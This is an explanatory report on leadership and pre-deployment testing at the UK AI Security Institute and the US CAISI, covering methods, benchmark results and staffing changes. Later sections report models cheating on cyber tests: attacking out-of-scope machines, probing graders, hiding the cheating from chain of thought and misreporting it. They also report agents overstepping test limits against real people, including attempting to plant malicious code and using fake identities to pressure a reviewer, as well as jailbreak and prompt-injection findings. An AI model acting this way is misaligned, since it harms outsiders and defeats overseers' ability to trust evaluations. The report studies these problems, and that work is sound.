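# Who leads pre-deployment testing at national AI safety and security institutes

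## What is a pre-deployment test, and what did the first joint UK–US tests show?

In a pre-deployment test, outsiders examine an AI model's abilities or safeguards before its developer releases it. In the United Kingdom and the United States, those outsiders include government staff. The British staff work at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The American staff work in a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. That body was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

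As of December 2026, Henry de Zoete directs UK AISI, and NIST director Arvind Raman is acting head of CAISSI. De Zoete was appointed in August, along with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The two may now share the top job, since UK AISI called both of them "Directors" when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November. Raman took over in July after Chris Fall resigned three months into the post, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

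The head of an institute often doesn't run its tests. A director deals with ministers, companies and Parliament. For example, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete in September to chase a meeting it had first requested in July. Running tests takes someone who can tell whether a model failed a task or the testers' own software got in its way. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed four different people as director, chief technology officer, chief scientist and research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, left that post at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnikell is a partial exception, having led UK AISI's research and evaluation teams as a deputy director, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.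 Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University whose confirmation NIST (2026) announced in July, also runs the whole of NIST.

### How a test runs

Developers have no general duty to give either institute access to their models, so a test starts with an agreement. The American agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026.

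The developer then gives the testers access to the model for a limited period. This version may not be the finished product. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the version of o1 OpenAI supplied in 2024 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. NIST wrote that developers also frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse a dangerous question, and testers then can't tell whether it could have answered.

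Next, the testers choose risk areas. For the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) picked biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They included software and AI development partly because a model might help somebody build another model capable of cyber attacks, even if it could not carry them out itself.

Testers next try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. For many of the 2024 tasks, the institutes turned the model into an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on a sealed-off virtual computer and added the output to the record. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full run, staff tried the setup on a separate set of practice tasks,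 manually checked the results for anything limiting the model's performance, and adjusted the prompts and tools.

A score means little on its own, so the testers give the same tasks to reference models, which are older models already in public use. If the new model does no better than one that people have used for months, its release probably adds little risk in the area tested.

Developers receive feedback privately, and both Anthropic and OpenAI received initial findings before they released their models. A public report may follow later, and it may be incomplete. The Sonnet report appeared four weeks after the model did, and UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models. According to NIST, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

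### Who can hold up a release

The developer can stop or postpone a release, but neither UK AISI nor the American body has the power to do so. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the US administration lacks the authority to make vetting compulsory and proposed a voluntary route. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. It complained that UK AISI has the technical skill but depends on companies' cooperation, according to the summary in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

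According to ITPro's *Reports*, from August 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has said he would consider regulation if it came to seem useful. He also said that only the UK and the US get access to frontier models before release. If he is right, the question of delay hardly arises yet for the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada.

Some criticism of the institutes is criticism of this arrangement. In a Commons debate in May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. But UK AISI has no means of preventing this. Its role is to "build an evidence base" for government decisions, as Narayan put it in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*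 (2026). Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh went further in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), writing that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they choose. That seems too strong, because governments also run tests, though their testers also work at the developer's invitation.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

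UK AISI alone tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. Both institutes then tested the upgraded version before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. The word "joint" slightly overstates their collaboration. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes UK AISI's blog as saying that they ran "separate but complementary tests", though they helped each other with method and interpretation. They took the same approach to o1, which OpenAI released in December, but did not test its safeguards. The upgraded Sonnet served as a reference model in the o1 tests.

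Both institutes tested cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. US AISI took 40 from Cybench, a public collection drawn from human competitions. UK AISI used 47, and experts had written 32 of these privately to lower the risk that a model had been trained on them. Reviewers graded the UK tasks by the skill a person would need. The grades included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the profession. The main measure was Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

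To test software and AI development, US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which the agent has to improve a machine-learning system. A score of 0% matches a simple starting solution, and 100% matches the best human result, or a perfect score where no human result exists. UK AISI wrote 14 tasks of its own, including some in general reasoning.

| Tasks | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model for Sonnet | o1 | Best reference model for o1 |
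|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Pass@10) | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert (Pass@10) | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice (Pass@10) | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (average score) | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

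The percentages are based on few tasks. On Cybench, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. o1 made the clearest gain, with 18. It solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. Elsewhere, o1 mostly matched or trailed earlier models. The institutes' report gives two figures for o1 on apprentice-level tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. There were 13 such tasks, and no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%, so 46% (six tasks) is perhaps the sounder figure.

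In biology, US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research tasks that human experts had also taken. Sonnet did much worse than the experts on DNA cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It matched them on tables and, with a programming tool, slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences. o1 also matched the experts on tables, and it matched them on cloning when US AISI took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says the test of Sonnet's safeguards found significant shortcomings.

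Newer models have long overtaken both of these, but comparing the two reports is still useful because the upgraded Sonnet appears in each. In about a month, its apprentice-level cyber score rose from 36% to 46%, while its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to no more than 49%. On one Cybench challenge, it succeeded in seven out of ten attempts the first time and all ten the second. The model was the same or nearly so (the first test used a pre-release copy), but the testing had changed. On MLAgentBench, for instance, US AISI had gone from five attempts of up to 60 messages to ten attempts of up to 100, with a new cap on running time. With so few tasks, chance must account for some of the movement too.

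### Why a test can find an ability but hardly rule one out

When an agent finds the hidden string, this shows that the model can do that task with those tools. Inability is only one of several possible explanations for a failure.

Bad luck can also make a model look less capable than it is. Both versions of Sonnet solved a British challenge named "my first pwnie" in one attempt out of ten, while o1 failed all ten. But a model with a true success rate of one in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so o1's result is very weak evidence that it was worse. In general, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone who can easily check results and try a thousand times can succeed with a much lower rate.

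More attempts would correct for luck but not for poor elicitation. UK AISI found faults in its own tools while testing Sonnet, and scores rose when it repaired them. The institutes also spent much less per task than a person's work would have cost, and they warned that their results might understate what the models could do. Users have months to find better techniques, while the testers had little time. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the same worry about UK AISI's earlier solo test, that an evaluator with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users later bring out.

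Testers can make a negative result more convincing, though not conclusive, by giving the model hints or longer runs. When Sonnet failed a hard challenge that involved three security holes, UK AISI gave it hints. Sonnet then consistently found two of the holes, but even with more help it showed no sign of managing the core of the task. US AISI checked whether longer runs would help and found that halving Sonnet's allowance on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered its score by less than one percentage point. o1, by contrast, kept solving new challenges after the other models had levelled off, and UK AISI said it could not assess "the ceiling of capabilities" for o1.

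The results of each test also apply only to the skills it covered. UK AISI ran no automated tests of social engineering, and none of its tasks required the skill of a state-backed attacker.

Positive results also need careful interpretation, because success on a benchmark does not show that a model would cause harm in the world. When US AISI rewrote 200 of the biology questions so that o1 had to produce its own answers, scores generally fell, and some of the wrong answers were off by only one. This suggests that the listed options had helped the model. Both reports recommended studies of human uplift, which measure how much better people do a real task with a model's help. Two years later, the method is still being developed, and NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

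In both reports, the institutes warned against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. That warning follows from the reasoning above. Narayan has since said that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences, as Stan reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (2026).

### Joint testing after 2024

The two institutes kept working with the same developers and paid more attention to safeguards. Both examined several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get around a model's restrictions, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after, and that the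 company kept giving them newer versions to attack. The public record of joint work is thinner for 2026. NIST did not say in its May announcement how many of its 40-odd evaluations it had run with UK AISI.

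## Who has led testing in the United Kingdom?

UK AISI has had three directors: Oliver Ilott until autumn 2025, Adam Beaumont until August 2026 and Henry de Zoete since then. Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving and Nate Burnikell led much of the technical work. Leung and Burnikell joined before the institute existed, when a taskforce of a few people did the government's testing.

### The taskforce of 2023

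Ministers first called that team the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June 2023. He recalled in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that he had found only one AI researcher in the science department. Eleven months later, what he called "a startup inside the government" had more than 30 technical researchers.

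Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, was the taskforce's research director. In May 2024 Hogarth listed him as one of the institute's three research directors, alongside Irving and Chris Summerfield, another Oxford professor. Burnikell was the taskforce's head of safety. He had risen through the general civil service, and *Nate Burnikell* lists earlier jobs dealing with Covid-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees.

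For the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the taskforce prepared short demonstrations of what AI models could do. Its progress report that October listed four themes: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Demonstrations are weaker evidence than the tests that came later. They can show that a model is capable of something alarming, but without a fixed set of tasks and a reference model, they can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

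At the summit, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to work together on safety evaluations, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the institute. It had about two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. That month it announced that it had begun testing companies' models before release. It was examining whether models could help attackers in chemistry, biology or cyber operations, and how they might affect individuals and society.

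Hogarth confirmed in May that staff had tested a frontier model before its release, though he did not name the model. In April they had also tested models already in public use. Even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) defeated the safeguards on those models.

### The directors

Ilott ran the prime minister's domestic private office before he became the taskforce's director in 2023, and he stayed on as the institute's founding director. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 took place while he was director. In 2025 he was promoted to interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

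Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also mentions leading an AI research lab and managing crises during major terrorist incidents. Transformer took his appointment as a sign that the institute's shift towards national security would last. Ministers had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name earlier that year.

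The institute tested some much stronger models under Beaumont. In spring 2026 it tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to UK AISI's blog. Beaumont remained interim director throughout and returned to GCHQ after less than a year, UKTN reported.

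De Zoete advised the education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013, was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, and founded Look After My Bills, a company that helped households save money, according to Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He then served as Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024, leading the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute he now directs, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

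The Labour government brought him back in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, to attract investors and help British technology companies grow. He described himself as an angel investor in more than a hundred start-ups. Five months later he was running UK AISI. The two jobs are somewhat at odds, since the first involves courting AI companies and the second finding fault with their products. But the institute depends on those companies' cooperation, so a director who knows both the companies and ministers may be quite useful.

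### The people who ran the technical work

Leung helped found GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and was later governance lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She joined the government in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. From August 2025 she split her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she was the prime minister's AI adviser, as the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

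Leung kept the advisory post when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, but she left both that post and her job as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. She still advises the government in two smaller roles, as vice-chair of UK AISI and as security adviser to its AI Taskforce (a different body from the 2023 taskforce). The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" and did not name a new chief technology officer.

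Irving worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind before UK AISI recruited him. He was a research director by May 2024 and chief scientist by October, when he urged other technical people to join in a post on UK AISI's blog.

Burnikell became deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the evaluation teams. He has been chief strategy officer since August 2026. His move meant that two of the people who had shaped the testing since 2023 had changed roles within two months.

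It is unclear which department now houses the institute. DSIT housed it from the start, but in August UKTN described DSIT as scrapped. On 30 November the institute's website still listed it under DSIT, at the foot of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham, though that line may be out of date. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's move and the prime minister's office published the letter, so UK AISI seems to be working closely with the centre of government, whichever department it formally belongs to.

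### What they have said testing can show

These leaders have mostly described testing as a way to inform government, and have been fairly open about its limits. In May 2024, Hogarth wrote that it was critical to assess risks empirically to inform policymakers. But he thought many risks "won't be inherent to the model" and would come from how people deployed it. Better tests of the model would not remove those risks, so he also wanted the institute to ask how resilient society was.

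When he took over, Beaumont similarly told Transformer that nobody knows what AI will look like in 10 or 30 years, so government should "resist false certainty" and build up evidence that lets it act proportionately.

Leung's best-known contribution is *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper she co-wrote before her government job. The paper distinguished whether a model is able to do something dangerous from whether it is inclined to. The early British tests almost entirely measured ability, and inclination became a pressing practical problem for the testers only in 2026.

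De Zoete and Burnikell set out their views in a four-page letter to Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. The next day, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted the institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The letter is probably the source, though the newspaper attributed the finding to the institute and not to either man.

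Other statements have no named author and are best read as the institute's position. In October 2024, UK AISI argued that state testers can add something private testers can't, because they can use national security expertise to judge risks. It was concentrating on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Two months earlier, it had announced work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It presented these as a complement to testing. A test result can be one premise in a safety case, but someone must also defend the other premises.

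The institute has also published evidence that a low score on its own tests may partly reflect the limit on computing power. In mid-2026, its researchers raised the limit on how much computing power an agent could use in a test, which changed both the ability they measured and how fast AI appeared to be progressing.

### The July 2026 study of cheating

A high score can mislead too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that all five models examined sometimes cheated on the institute's cyber tests. Cheating here means pursuing a goal by breaking the rules or acting outside the scope of the task. The institute did not assume intent to deceive.

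The tests were capture-the-flag challenges like those in the joint tests of 2024, with rules that set out what the models could attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't part of the challenge, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software to see if it leaked the answer.

Reading every transcript would have taken too long, so the researchers had another language model check each run and flag violations. They revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. It could still miss some cases, so the rates are minimums. The figures are from Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and are based on 475 runs per model. The counts in the last column were calculated from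 the percentages.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Number out of 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

Chance could easily explain the gaps between neighbouring models, though probably not the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The researchers found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and they suspect that the details of its training matter more.

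Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, because an agent that finds the answer online gets the same credit as one that breaks into the system. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had succeeded undetected, they could have raised its success rate by up to 14 percentage points. For comparison, o1 led the best reference model on Cybench by 10 points in 2024.

The danger is greater with Pass@10, which requires only one success in ten attempts. If a model tries to cheat in 12.6% of runs, spread evenly over the tasks, the chance that it tries at least once in ten attempts at a task is 1 − 0.874¹⁰, or about 74%. Cheating is probably concentrated on the hardest tasks, which would lower that figure, but a false success on those tasks would also mislead testers most.

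Staff therefore check transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a score. As far as the institute knows, its published results contain no successful cheating, but its records would not show cheating that fooled the reviewers. The checking also takes time that testers may not have before a release. Cheating badly disrupted a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluation group.

Asking the models about cheating didn't solve the problem, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes as it works, didn't solve it either. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The researchers couldn't check this properly for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because they did not have full access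 to the models' reasoning, even though they were government testers with unusually good access.

In hindsight, one case in the study looks like a warning. A setup error had made a challenge impossible, and the model under test kept trying to get around the problem. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, but this set off a security alert and failed.

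### Agents that acted against real people

The institute published that study on 21 July. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and found that agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes the incident.

Staff had been comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

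Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and followed.

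The test was partly to blame. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. No one was watching the runs live, and the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge by permitted means.

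In the terms of Leung's 2023 paper, a test of the agent's ability had produced evidence about its inclination. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the agent understood that the people were real, which the institute could not establish. An agent that thought they were characters in an exercise would be less worrying than one that knew they were real, although the people affected would be no better off.

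Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (the part of GCHQ that protects British networks), said that detecting problems after they occur "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). UK AISI conceded that it had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

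The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on 1 October that most testing could resume (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Staff now control agents' internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. These changes make another incident less likely, but an agent with restricted access may perform worse in tests than it would for real attackers, who can use the whole internet. Scores from before and after the changes may also not be strictly comparable.

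Because of the incident, the institute was also running new simulations by late September to see whether models would attempt similar attacks on software projects without permission. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than the company's earlier models, according to UK AISI's blog.

### Looking earlier than release

A pre-deployment test is meant to catch danger before the public gets a model, but in both the cheating study and the incident, the agents misbehaved while researchers were using them. A developer's own staff may use a new model for months before release, so a test just before launch would come too late to protect them.

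In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, UK AISI argued that AI's abilities had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now emerge during development. It set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and offered to work on them with developers. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the paper as technical guidance. The institute wrote that it was not trying to impose requirements, though it hopes the work will later feed into formal standards.

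Companies may have good reasons to agree to this, including their own recent incidents. But the institute would be asking them for more access when its existing access isn't assured. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praised the institute's record and warned that its access to models before release had come under threat.

Examining a model during development also requires a way to tell what it is doing. In May 2026, UK AISI warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, added that the limits of many such techniques are still poorly understood.

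## Who has led testing in the United States?

Elizabeth Kelly directed US AISI from February 2024 until February 2025. In the 22 months since, the body has had a settled director of its own for only about three months, when Chris Fall led it in 2026, and the Commerce Department now says his appointment was temporary too. Meanwhile, White House officials have gained more say over what the body publishes and which governments see new models first.

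### Kelly, Christiano and the first agreements

Kelly was a White House aide before the Biden administration chose her as director, according to Awesome Capital's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves* (2025). Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer at the same time, but Paul Christiano took charge of testing when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety in April 2024. His job was to design and conduct tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

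Before becoming the US government's first head of testing, Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning AI systems with human interests. He also launched a project to test companies' models from outside, which is now part of METR, the group that encountered so much cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

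The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within months. According to official slides from NIST (2026), the institute's agreements with developers give testers access to models and a waiver of the companies' terms of service, which would otherwise forbid them to jailbreak a model or probe it for security holes.

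Elon Musk's xAI had also signed an agreement with the office by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). At the time, Musk's government cost-cutting team, DOGE, was threatening the office's future.

### From US AISI to US CAISI

Unnamed sources disclosed Kelly's February 2025 departure as world leaders were heading to an AI summit in Paris, to which the institute's staff were not invited. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that a week later the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation, but by early March the institute had escaped the cuts. Axios credited pressure from Congress, support in the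 technology industry and the staff's expertise.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, turned the institute into US CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The change was less drastic than his complaint suggests. The body stayed within NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to slides by NIST's acting director, Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*. It kept testing models for dangerous abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology. It also chairs the TRAINS taskforce, through which the National Security Agency and other parts of government contribute expertise.

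Its purpose did shift, though. Under the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it was to study advanced Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they followed Communist Party positions. By March 2026, its priorities included spreading American AI and tracking competition with China, as well as security.

It is unclear who ran US CAISI from day to day until spring 2026. Craig Burkhardt was acting head of NIST in June 2025, but he may not have managed the centre itself. NIST's March 2026 slides introduce the centre through Andrew Kane, its chief of staff, and name neither a director nor a head of testing. Kane may have been in charge, but his title alone doesn't establish that. The centre published its 2026 evaluations under its own name, so they don't show who led the technical work after Christiano.

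### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he was out of the job within days. The two accounts of how this happened both rely largely on unnamed sources.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Fall instead of Burns while Burns was still going through the joining process. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to a note under the article, an earlier version said Burns would leave the centre, which suggests that his status was confusing even at the time.

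In the second account, he held the job and then lost it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) put his tenure at four days. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said without naming him that he was hired and then fired. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

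The disagreement about timing may be trivial, because someone can start work before the paperwork is finished. It matters more who made the decision and why. The Post's explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. But the department said publicly only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

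Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. His main public statement on testing, in May, was that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding advanced AI and what it means for national security. The institute's scientific managers changed their language much less than the politicians overseeing it did. Under Biden, NIST had described the institute's work in similar terms, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also spoken of "measurement science".

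Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official then told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The April statement that Mitchell quoted had called him "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. In August Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited press reports in a letter asking the department why the White House had "ousted" both Burns and Fall. There is little public evidence that anyone forced Fall out, but as of December the department has not named a successor, and Arvind Raman is still acting head.

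Raman was sworn in as NIST director on 30 June, three weeks before he took on the second job. He joined Purdue University in 2000 and researched atomic force microscopy (a way of imaging very small surfaces), human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). He had also worked with NIST's nanotechnology researchers. He therefore knows measurement well, but his background is not in testing AI models.

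### What the published evaluations found

US CAISI's best-known public evaluations are of Chinese models, which it tested after release. The developers had published the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the centre could download them without needing an agreement.

The centre published its first large evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulation,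 hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The results support an American lead in ability and security at that time, but including his boast makes a technical finding look promotional.

In April 2026 the centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 roughly level with models only two months old. US CAISI (2026) had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look bad. A selection of the scores shows where the two sets of tests diverged:

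| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hard cyber challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
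| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

On the last three benchmarks, which developers know well, V4 was close behind Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It was much further behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond and on PortBench, which the centre keeps private. Questions from the well-known benchmarks may have leaked into V4's training data, or its developer may have focused on them. V4 may also be weaker at long tasks that require using tools. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

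The centre combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The centre fitted both values to the results, then put ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

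The eight-month figure comes from comparing V4's score with those of earlier American models. It depends on the choice of benchmarks and on giving all five fields equal weight. For mathematics alone, there would be hardly any lag. The report also found that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's models more expensive.

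### The May agreements and the halt to reports

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST called all three new, though xAI had signed an agreement with US AISI the year before. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's directives. Later that month the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

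More companies were now giving the centre models before release, but in June administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this account from unnamed sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. The centre was to continue testing and sharing results within government.

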